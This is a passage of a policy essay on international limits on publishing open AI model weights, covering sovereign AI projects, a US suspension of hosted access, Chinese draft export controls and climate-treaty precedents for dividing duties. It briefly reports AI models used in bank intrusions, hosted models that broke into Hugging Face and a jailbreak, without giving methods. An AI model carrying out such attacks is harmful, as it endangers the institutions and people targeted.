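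The alternative is to train a national model from scratch, as about 40 per cent of the model projects do. CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Differences in funding explain much of why restrictions would hurt some countries more than others. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds. By contrast, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing for African universities. The Takshashila Institution estimates that a frontier open-weight model costs $200 million, so the grant would pay for about 2 per cent of one. If the supply of strong open weights stopped, Japan could at least try to replace them. Whether countries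 that can't do so have a claim to lighter duties is a separate question.

These governments are publishers as well as users. In January 2026, 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the index had released their weights or announced that they would. A capability threshold near the frontier would exempt almost all of them, but a cap on training computation might not. SK Telecom and its partners, with support from the South Korean government, trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

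6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The run's compute is a fifth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but twice the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty would have prohibited it. A country that adapted existing weights would be less constrained. Under the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, it could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion extra tokens in one run.

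South Korea also shows why countries that use open weights could benefit from restrictions. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The reports do not establish that the attacker ran the weights privately, since DeepSeek also sells hosted access.

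### What a foreign state loses with hosted access

A government that can't get the weights of a model could subscribe to a hosted one, and would often get a better model without buying chips. But another government can then cut it off, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on 12 June without details of the security concern behind it. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Citizens of allied countries were not exempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the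 order.

Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and it was back online worldwide by the next day. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release.

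The suspension lasted less than three weeks and didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so many customers probably lost little. But a hospital or tax office planning for the next ten years has to consider a longer suspension. Regaining access would depend on talks between an American company and the American government, which in June restored access to American organisations first.

Chinese legal scholars, whose work the Jamestown Foundation summarises, also warn that when a state relies on a foreign hosted model, its data leaves the country and its officials cannot inspect the system. A contract with a domestic host would solve both problems, but the host could still end the service, and few countries have a company that hosts a frontier model. CNAS finds that most governments with model projects want to be able to run, modify and govern a model at home, free of a foreign company's API or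 licence terms.

The order may also have made Chinese weights more attractive. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports a prediction by Saif Khan, a technology policy specialist, that much of the world would now prefer them to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". He said this within two weeks of the order, well before developers could have chosen a base model in response and built on it. Llama was still the most common base in the CNAS index at mid-year.

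### China's own restrictions

Chinese weights are a reliable alternative only if China keeps allowing their release. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source and openness. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they misread the speech. Xi also called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

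Webster notes that Chinese officials could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but chose not to. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change them. He wrote this on 17 August, eight days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which proved far better at building attacks than its predecessor.

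In early July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed a three-tier scheme in May, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Developers would register ordinary open models with a regulator, submit frontier models to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle keep models vital to national security closed.

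On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. The controls would apply when a company deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would exempt technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licences. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data.

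The draft is therefore stricter about transferring the model than about providing hosted access to it, the distinction supporters of heavier restrictions want. The ministry gave misuse as one reason, including models that write and modify malicious software by themselves. It may also want to keep valuable technology in the country, since the same draft covers solar panels.

The effect of the controls would depend on which technologies are listed and how simple the licences are. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

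### Rules on origin and rules on release

Many American proposals, including the joint House report of November, would restrict models because they are Chinese, whether or not anyone can download them. The committee chairmen behind the report compare Chinese models with DJI's drones and with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress is paying $5 billion to remove. They worry about the Chinese state's support for the developers, capabilities copied from American models and behaviour that ordinary tests may miss.

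Worries about hidden flaws in Chinese models apply to Kimi K3 whether a company downloads it or uses Moonshot's API, but they don't apply to Amazon's Ergo. Once either model's weights are published, nobody can recall them and the developer can't monitor their use. Evidence of hidden flaws in a Chinese model is therefore no reason to stop Amazon from publishing, and evidence that published weights can't be recalled doesn't support a ban on Chinese models alone.

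Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing. One law, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such a rule is a suitable response to the worry about hidden behaviour because it protects sensitive systems and leaves other users free to choose. In September the Trump administration was reportedly considering much broader measures, including an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

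Each kind of rule puts the burden on different people.

| Measure | Developers it restricts | Users who could lose future models |
|---|---|---|
| American rule on release | Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and Google and OpenAI for their open models | Projects built on Llama or Gemma, such as those in Chile, Greece and Ukraine |
| American ban on Chinese models | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in the American market | American companies that build on Chinese weights |
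| Chinese controls on exporting weights | The same four companies | American companies, and projects built on Qwen, such as those in Thailand and Uganda |
| Rule on release in every country | All of these developers, and Mistral | All of these users, and projects built on Mistral, such as those in Poland and Bulgaria |

If the United States alone restricted release, it would cut off the source of about three fifths of the known foreign base models but leave the Chinese ones available. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that this would favour American developers of closed models and let other countries take the lead in open ones.

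Restricting the release of weights in every country would avoid favouring one nation's developers, but it would be hardest on countries such as Uganda or Chile, because they could not switch to a foreign supplier that still released weights.

### Dependence on free weights

Sharma argues that open weights often give a country less independence than they seem to. If so, losing access to new ones would reduce its independence less. Users can keep the weights they download, but running them takes chips, cloud services and trained engineers, which Chinese companies also supply. Alibaba gives away Qwen partly to bring customers to its cloud business. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, so both the United States and reliance on Chinese suppliers limited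 its independence.

Sharma cites Ethiopia as a precedent. In 2006, the country accepted $1.5 billion in credit from the Chinese company ZTE to build a national telephone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some. With AI models, Sharma expects the supplier's power to come from the next release, which the user does not have yet.

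American technology creates a similar dependence. CNAS reports that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in its index, and that a national data centre usually replaces reliance on American cloud companies with reliance on American hardware. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europe would merely exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese weights uncritically.

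Losing a supplier of open weights harms a developer more slowly than losing a host. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, K2-Think, which is built on Qwen, would still work as well the next day, but it would fall further behind each month. Its developers could use that time to find another base model.

Sharma agrees that the dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. Many projects already use more than one base model. In January, the 23 projects in the CNAS index that disclosed an existing base reported 36 uses of base models in total. Having several suppliers to choose from protects these projects, and restricting releases would reduce that choice even if it left every existing copy in place.

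## Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments that want lighter duties for poorer countries usually appeal to common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from environmental law. Under this principle, all states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its resources. Several groups want to extend the principle to AI, in which case a rule on publishing weights might have to impose lighter duties on Chile or Uganda than on the United States. The principle suits some duties, such as paying for tests, much better than it suits a limit on what anyone may publish.

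### From Rio to Paris

At the Earth Summit in June 1992, governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. In Principle 7, they agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The developed countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because the pressure their societies put on the environment had helped cause the problem, and because the "technologies and financial resources they command" made them able to deal with it.

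In a written statement at the summit, the United States agreed that rich countries should lead, but only because of their wealth and expertise. It denied that Principle 7 made rich countries liable for anything or reduced what developing countries had to do.

The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), signed at the same summit, shifted the wording towards ability. Under Article 3.1, states should protect the climate in accordance with their differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The article does not mention past contributions. Article 3.2 adds that states should give full consideration to developing countries that would have to bear "a disproportionate or abnormal burden".

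The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by dividing states into two groups. States on a fixed list, mostly the rich countries of the early 1990s and the former Eastern bloc, had numerical limits on their emissions, and all other states had none. That summer the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The list also became outdated. South Korea had joined the OECD, a group of rich economies, in 1996 but had no target, and China still had none when it became the largest emitter about ten years later.

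The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned the list. The principle now applies in light of different national circumstances, and every state sets its own contribution, which should reflect its "highest possible ambition". *Equity & Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (Rajamani, 2016) calls this "self-differentiation". Self-differentiation applies to cutting emissions, while the reporting rules give flexibility to the developing countries that need it. Developed countries should still lead, and developing countries should receive support.

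In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty varies with the state's capabilities. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) objects that the court acknowledged historical responsibility without explaining how it changes any state's duties. On this view, poor countries lose the basis for claiming money as something owed to them and have to ask for it as aid.

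### Shue and Caney on unequal burdens

In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), the American philosopher Henry Shue defends three grounds for unequal burdens:

1. **Past contribution:** someone who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens, at least as large as that advantage.
2. **Ability to pay:** when several parties must contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
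3. **Basic needs:** when some people have too little for a decent life and others have far more than enough, everyone should have a guaranteed minimum.

Shue did not have to choose between these principles, because he thought that under all of them rich industrial countries should pay to protect the environment. Those countries had caused most of the damage, had the most money and could pay without falling anywhere near the minimum.

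The British philosopher Simon Caney thinks past contribution is not enough without the other two. Many of the people who burned coal in the nineteenth century could not have known the effect, and all of them are dead. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), Caney proposes that people should pay for the climate change they cause unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. This leaves some harm that nobody alive can fairly be charged for. He thinks the wealthy should pay for this harm, and those whose wealth arose unjustly should pay more of it.

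Caney's worries about past contribution matter less for AI, because the companies that published today's strongest weights still exist and knew about the danger of misuse when they released them. But two other differences weaken the claim that a publisher owes a debt.

One difference between open weights and historical emissions is that publishers gave the weights away. Critics of charging rich countries for old emissions say that poor countries also gained from industrialisation. Shue answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for those gains. That answer does not apply to open weights. When Alibaba published Qwen, it exposed people in Uganda to some risk of misuse, but it also gave Ugandan developers a free base model.

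Old models also lose importance, unlike old emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide that a factory emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, on top of everything emitted since. A weak model from 2023 is still on people's disks, but it adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do with GLM-5.3. A long record of releases therefore creates less responsibility than a long record of emissions, and most of the responsibility falls on whoever published the most capable model so far.

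### Four countries

The United States has by far the most resources. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites more than 4,400 data centres there, compared with about 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out Chinese state funding and count small data centres the same as large ones, but no plausible correction would reverse it. The United States should therefore carry the largest share of the responsibility if shares are based on ability to pay.

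How much the United States has contributed to the risk depends on what one counts. It is far ahead in computing power, but that mainly indicates who has gained from AI. A trained model doesn't expose strangers to misuse until somebody offers it to users, publishes it or loses control of it. American companies keep their best weights closed, so they now contribute less than Chinese companies to the risk from releases. They may still contribute more to the total risk from AI, which includes the risk from hosted models such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

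China leads in open weights, so a standard based on past contribution to release risk would assign responsibility to China first. Its ability to pay is mixed, because it has the world's second-largest economy but its income per person is roughly a sixth of America's. It also calls itself a developing country and had no emission target under the Kyoto Protocol.

In September 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that the country would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept its status as a developing country, although some people took the announcement to mean that it had given this up. According to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025), China's WTO envoy, Li Yihong, explained the next day that the country was still a developing one "within the WTO framework or in any other context". It was also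 keeping its special rights under existing WTO agreements, and the announcement did not affect its rights in other international bodies. China could therefore still ask for lighter duties in a treaty on AI, though its decision at the WTO shows that a government can keep developing-country status without seeking new privileges.

China would gain little by appealing to basic needs in an argument about restricting weights. Hundreds of millions of people there live on modest incomes, which is a reason not to tax them heavily for an international testing fund, but it doesn't justify letting Moonshot publish a dangerous model. In an earlier essay, Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, such as those from a poor family's cooking fire, from luxury emissions. Publishing a frontier model is not a subsistence activity for anyone, though using one to run a clinic might come close.

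France is rich and has one notable publisher of model weights, Mistral. If obligations were based on ability to pay, France would owe a good deal, and more per person than China. It would owe much less than China if they were based on contribution to release risk, because Mistral's models are not the strongest that people can download.

A low-income country that downloads open models but trains none owes little or nothing on all three grounds. It has contributed nothing to the risk, it can't afford much, and the guaranteed minimum protects it from having to pay.

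| Ground | United States | China | France | Low-income user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past contribution, by computing power | Largest | Large | Small | None |
| Past contribution, by capable weights published | Large, now second | Largest | Small | None |
| Ability to pay | Highest | High in total, moderate per person | High per person, smaller in total | Very low |
| Basic needs | No relief | Relief for poor households, not for AI companies | No relief | Relief from paying |
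| Limit on release risk | Restricts Amazon later than Moonshot | Restricts Moonshot first | Restricts Mistral if it reaches the limit | Nothing to restrict, but loses future models |

The last row differs from the others because a limit on release risk depends on the next model, not on the wealth or history of the country it comes from. For example, a limit at the level of today's best hosted models would stop Moonshot before it stopped Amazon.

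The duty to stop publishing frontier weights would fall mainly on China, although by ability to pay the United States should bear much of the cost. The United States has the most money, but it could comply with a ban at almost no cost because its leading companies don't publish their frontier weights anyway. Moonshot and Z.ai would have to change their business, and China has less computing power for hosting models instead. In climate policy, the states that Shue thought should pay were also the ones with the most emissions to cut.

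The limit can still be fair to China if other states help pay for it. Differences in ability to pay are a reason to move money between states, but they don't make a dangerous release safer.

### Demands to apply the principle to AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the proposal with the strongest links to Chinese industry. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. Contributors included Tencent, ZTE and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company is one of the main publishers of open weights.

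Proponents of common but differentiated responsibilities argue that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over the rules. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven had taken part in all of them. Proponents propose setting each country's obligations by its level of development, its technological capacity and the strength of its existing institutions. They cite as precedents the principle's use in climate agreements and the WTO's special treatment of developing countries. Leading developers would remain responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

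The criteria conflict in China's own case. Alibaba and Moonshot are leading developers and would owe the full duty if it depended on technological capacity, but China might claim a lighter one based on its level of development. The World Internet Conference does not rank the criteria. It proposes no rule on publishing weights, although it wants international rules for sensitive resources such as computing power and "open-source algorithms", and a way to halt dangerous deployments in an emergency.

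Under the heading of common but differentiated responsibilities, civil society groups in developing countries have asked instead for global commitments to "underwrite" locally led AI infrastructure and models in those countries. Two networks of these groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the request in a joint statement in July 2026, before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CIPESA (2026), an African member organisation, published the statement in full. The networks say that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land and energy without sharing the gains.

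This resembles Caney's argument that people whose wealth arose unjustly should pay more. It concerns who profited from AI and at whose expense, so it applies to Anthropic's hosted models as much as to Alibaba's open ones. If the facts are right, it supports a transfer of money, but it gives no reason to let one country publish models that another may not.

In an earlier submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognise the principle as a "ground norm" for governing AI. It also asked for public funding of a network of research centres, which it calls a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. It described open models, open data and open-source software and computing as "necessary, but not sufficient" for spreading the benefits. It wanted the Dialogue to examine what else would help, such as public incentives and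 community-led stewardship of data.

Neither the submission nor the joint statement applies the principle to releases of weights. Both call for precaution in developing AI, and the statement also calls for a moratorium on selling or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. Strict precaution might delay the open models that the countries of the groups' members build on. Neither text discusses this, so it is unclear whether the groups would support or oppose a limit on release.

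Many organisations make related demands about development without asking for lighter safety limits. For example, the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and asks for benefit-sharing. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) points out that governments promised in the UN's Global Digital Compact to increase investment in "open artificial intelligence models". A rule that stopped harmless releases would conflict with that promise, but a narrow limit on dangerous releases need not, because governments could still fund models below the limit.

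ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes calls for "differentiated governance", which would restrict abilities above certain thresholds and keep smaller models fully open. Despite the similar name, this scheme differentiates between models by danger, not between countries, so it would treat a dangerous model from a poor country the same as one from a rich country.

### Emissions add up, but one release is enough

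A lighter limit for some states would defeat the purpose of a rule on weights much more easily than it defeats that of a climate agreement. The damage from greenhouse gases depends on total emissions. Suppose the world emits 1,000 units a year and agrees to halve this, but exempts a state that emits 20. The other states would then cut 490 units instead of 500, which is still 98 per cent of the agreement's aim.

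An attacker needs only one copy of one capable model. If 19 of the 20 states with advanced developers forbid publication above some level but the last is exempt and permits it, people everywhere can download the model from there, however small that state's share of the world's AI industry.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagines a flat island where each landowner builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. When a storm comes, the whole island floods through the lowest wall, however high the others are. It would therefore be foolish to let the poorest landowner build a lower wall, but it would make sense for his neighbours to help him build one as high as theirs.

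The World Internet Conference gives much the same warning under the name "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. It says a gap in one country's regulation could become a risk for the whole world, but does not explain how this fits with its request for unequal obligations.

The Paris Agreement lets each state set its own target. Applied to AI weights, that approach would fail because attackers would use models from the state with the loosest limit on releases. The Kyoto Protocol's approach, which set targets for only some states, would also fail because China, which now publishes the strongest weights, had no target.

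Countries also differ in what they stand to gain or lose from the limit. Small island states have little to lose and a great deal to gain when large emitters cut back, so they press for both rapid cuts and financial support, according to The Global Observatory. A low-income country that uses AI models has divided interests. It may have few specialists to defend its hospitals against cyberattacks, which is a reason to want strict limits on releases abroad, but it also depends on those releases for models it can run itself.

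The sea-wall comparison slightly overstates the problem, because an exempt state may take time to publish anything dangerous. The formula from Commey's release model, e^(−λt), can show how much this delay matters. In the earlier example, a rule for all developers cut λ, the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, from 0.95 to 0.35. The table adds back the share of releases that would come from an exempt state.

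| Exempt state's share of releases | λ | Attackers still without a substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 70% |
| One sixtieth | 0.36 | 70% |
| One third | 0.55 | 58% |
| Nine tenths | 0.89 | 41% |
| All | 0.95 | 39% |

The rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that exempting a country with hardly any developers would do little harm in the first year, while exempting one that publishes most of the strong models would undo nearly all the rule's benefit.

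A small country's share might not stay small, however. If other states banned publishing weights, the exempt country would be the only lawful place to do it, and companies could move there, much as shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. Factories also move to escape climate rules, but the damage is proportional to the emissions that move, whereas a single AI company could be enough to undermine the restrictions. The company would not have to train a model from scratch in its new home, since Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 from later training on the same base.

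States that had accepted the limit could forbid their own companies to publish through an exempt country, which would block the simplest way around the limit. They would have more trouble stopping a new company founded there by engineers who had left one of those companies.

### One limit, different duties

Supporters of the principle can reply that a common limit is compatible with unequal duties. The Rio Declaration combines the two. In Principle 11, governments accepted that one country's environmental standards may be inappropriate for others, especially developing countries. In Principle 2, they agreed that every state must ensure that activities under its control do not damage the environment beyond its borders, with no exception for poor states. By analogy, a poor country could set its own rules for a chatbot that only its citizens use, but the common limit would apply to weights published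 there, because they reach everyone.

The WTO gives developing countries longer transition periods, reduced commitments and help in building capacity, according to Lenk in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. For released AI weights, the weakest-link problem rules out reduced commitments, because they would mean lighter limits for some countries. Longer transitions and practical help are more promising.

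A government with no AI regulator could have several years to set up a licensing office, train inspectors and begin regular reports. Cai and Guan recommend phased rules of this kind for countries with little capacity, and the Paris Agreement allows similar flexibility on reporting. But extra time to comply with the limit on releasing weights would have permanent effects, because weights published during the grace period would remain available after it ended. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a grace period for ozone-destroying chemicals, but they emitted a finite quantity of gas during it.

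Such a period would also help very few countries, because a country whose developers are years away from the limit doesn't need permission to exceed it. Developers close enough to use the permission would also be close enough to cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

Training caps can vary more between countries than release limits can, because a model can stay private after training. South Korea's A.X K1 used about twice as much computation as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. A higher training cap for countries well behind the frontier would let them develop models like it, while the limit on releases stayed the same for everyone. Scher and colleagues would probably object that a cap is useful only if nobody can exceed it, since they fear that a single training run could produce a model its developer can't control. The higher cap is therefore safer if the concern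 is misuse of published weights than if it is superintelligence.

**Funding.** States can divide the bill for testing and enforcement according to income. The United Nations already does this for its regular budget, starting from national income and lowering the share of countries with heavy debt or low income per person. For 2025 to 2027 the United States pays 22 per cent, the maximum, while China pays about 20 per cent and France just under 4. No least developed country pays more than 0.01 per cent. If a testing fund cost $100 million a year, the same shares would give these bills:

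| Contributor | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| United States | $22 million |
| China | About $20 million |
| France | About $3.9 million |
| A least developed country | At most $10,000 |

Under the UN scale, China pays nearly as much as the United States, despite calling itself a developing country. A scale based on AI investment would shift most of the bill to the United States, and one based on releases of capable weights would shift most of it to China. The UN scale has the advantage that both countries already accept it for another purpose, but it ignores how much each country contributes to the risk. Governments could add a fee for each model that needs a full assessment, and charge it to the publisher as long as this did not deter releases that mostly benefit others.

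A developer in a country without a testing institute could have its models tested by one abroad. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared scientific capacity. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a global AI centre to coordinate technical assistance, modelled on the UN's network for climate technology. Either could let a government meet a demanding standard even if it lacks the staff to check compliance itself.

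Such help would also address a weakness in the duty that the International Court of Justice described. It is a duty of conduct, which means that a state must do what it reasonably can but doesn't break the law merely because harm occurs. A poor state with two inspectors might do everything the law requires and still miss a dangerous release, and the weights would then be public. Other states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for its inspectors, one that rich countries often lack when they are asked to fund development.

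Governments would have to trust the testers. If American and British institutes did all the testing, a Chinese company or a ministry in Brazil might suspect them of protecting American companies' hosted models. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends on countries being able to evaluate models for themselves, and that being listed as a signatory is not enough. Training local evaluators would take longer than offering tests as a service, but governments would have more reason to accept an unwelcome result from their own evaluators.

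These measures mostly help states that have something to regulate. A country that only uses open models has no releases to test and pays almost nothing, but it loses models that developers elsewhere may no longer publish. Climate negotiators have dealt with a similar loss. Besides the clause on disproportionate burdens, the climate convention requires states to consider developing countries harmed by measures against climate change, such as those that depend on oil exports. Applying common but differentiated responsibilities only to duties would not address the loss of models. Excusing Uganda from its share of the testing fund would save it at most $10,000 a year, but would not replace the next version of Qwen if that version were not released.

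## Compensation, guaranteed access and consent

Countries that would lose access to future open-weight models might still accept a limit on releases if the states that gain from it compensated them, or if they had helped set the limit. Either condition can be met without the other, since a government can compensate people without asking them, and people can agree to a burden without getting anything in return.

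### The driver with epilepsy

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a driver with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can know that in advance, so other people forbid him to drive. This is a serious loss in a society built around cars, and he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick asks why the driver should bear the whole burden of other people's inability to tell which drivers are harmless. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid an action because it might harm them, even if it only might, must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

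The obvious objection is that nobody has to pay other people not to endanger them. A stranger may stop a man from playing Russian roulette on him without owing the man anything. Nozick agrees, and he also thinks that people living near a factory don't owe its owner the profits he loses when they stop him from using a cheap but dangerous process. He therefore limits the principle to important activities that almost everyone takes part in, such as driving, and measures disadvantage against the normal situation. The factory owner is worse off, but he doesn't count as disadvantaged because he can still earn a living by safe methods, as other people do.

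The limit is hard to apply, because a dangerous process is also a way of earning a living, which almost everyone does. Handfield points out in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* that Nozick admits he has no theory of disadvantage, although his justification of a minimal state relies heavily on the idea. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that this justification fails at every step. The driver's claim still seems reasonable, because it doesn't depend on any theory of the state.

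A company that publishes frontier weights resembles the factory owner. Very few people publish such models, and a company barred from publishing one can still host it or publish a weaker one. It may earn less, but under Nozick's principle nobody owes it the difference. Paying publishers to withhold weights could also encourage them to build dangerous models. In the 2000s, a United Nations scheme paid chemical factories to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a certain refrigerant. Some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant so they would have more of the gas to destroy.

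A country that relied on the weights is more like a passenger whom the driver used to take to work for free. Strictly, the principle doesn't cover the passenger, since the ban doesn't forbid him from doing anything and the driver could have stopped giving him lifts at any time. Publishers can stop too, and Alibaba has already stopped publishing some of its best models. But here other people ended the lifts for their own safety, and the passenger now lacks something that most people around him have. The driver had a claim because the ban left him worse off than normal, and the same becomes true of a country without near-frontier AI as that AI becomes as ordinary as driving. The country therefore has a better claim than the publisher, though only to an adequate substitute. On Handfield's reading, Nozick would measure the loss by an objective standard and ignore any special attachment to the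 forbidden activity.

The country also gains some safety from the limit, which reduces what others owe it. Suppose a limit on releases brings safety worth 90 units to rich states and 10 to countries that relied on open weights, while those countries lose models worth 30. The rich states could compensate them for the remaining 20 and still be 70 ahead. If the limit brought only 25 units of safety in total, the gains would be too small to cover the losses. Nozick concludes that a prohibition should not go ahead in that case, so the duty to compensate also rules out bans whose losses exceed their gains.

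### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. China and India still would not join without help switching to substitutes, so the parties added a fund in 1990. Article 10 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning costs a country would not otherwise have had. Rich countries pay into it in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, on top of their other aid.

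| Chemicals | Limit for rich countries | Limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs, an early substitute | Zero from 2020, with small exceptions | Zero from 2030, with small exceptions |
| HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate | 15% of the baseline from 2036 | 20% from 2045, or 15% from 2047 for a second group |

For the chemicals that destroy ozone, everyone ends at zero and only the dates differ. For HFCs, most developing countries may keep slightly more.

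The fund began with $240 million for 1991 to 1993. By December 2025, its executive committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP (2026), the treaty's expert panel on technology and economics. That is about $30 million per country over 35 years. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons (once used in fire extinguishers), according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent. The fund was only partly responsible, since industry also found workable substitutes and the treaty restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

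Article 5 of the treaty also states that developing countries' compliance will depend on rich countries providing finance and technology. If a government has done what it can and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may report this, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it before their next meeting.

The money has recently become less reliable. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The parties agreed on $695 million, 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Only $360 million of it is new money, the smallest contribution since the fund's first three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate and says it makes use of unspent funds, but many delegates thought it fell short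 of real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A country that accepts a permanent limit in return for regular payments risks those payments shrinking.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

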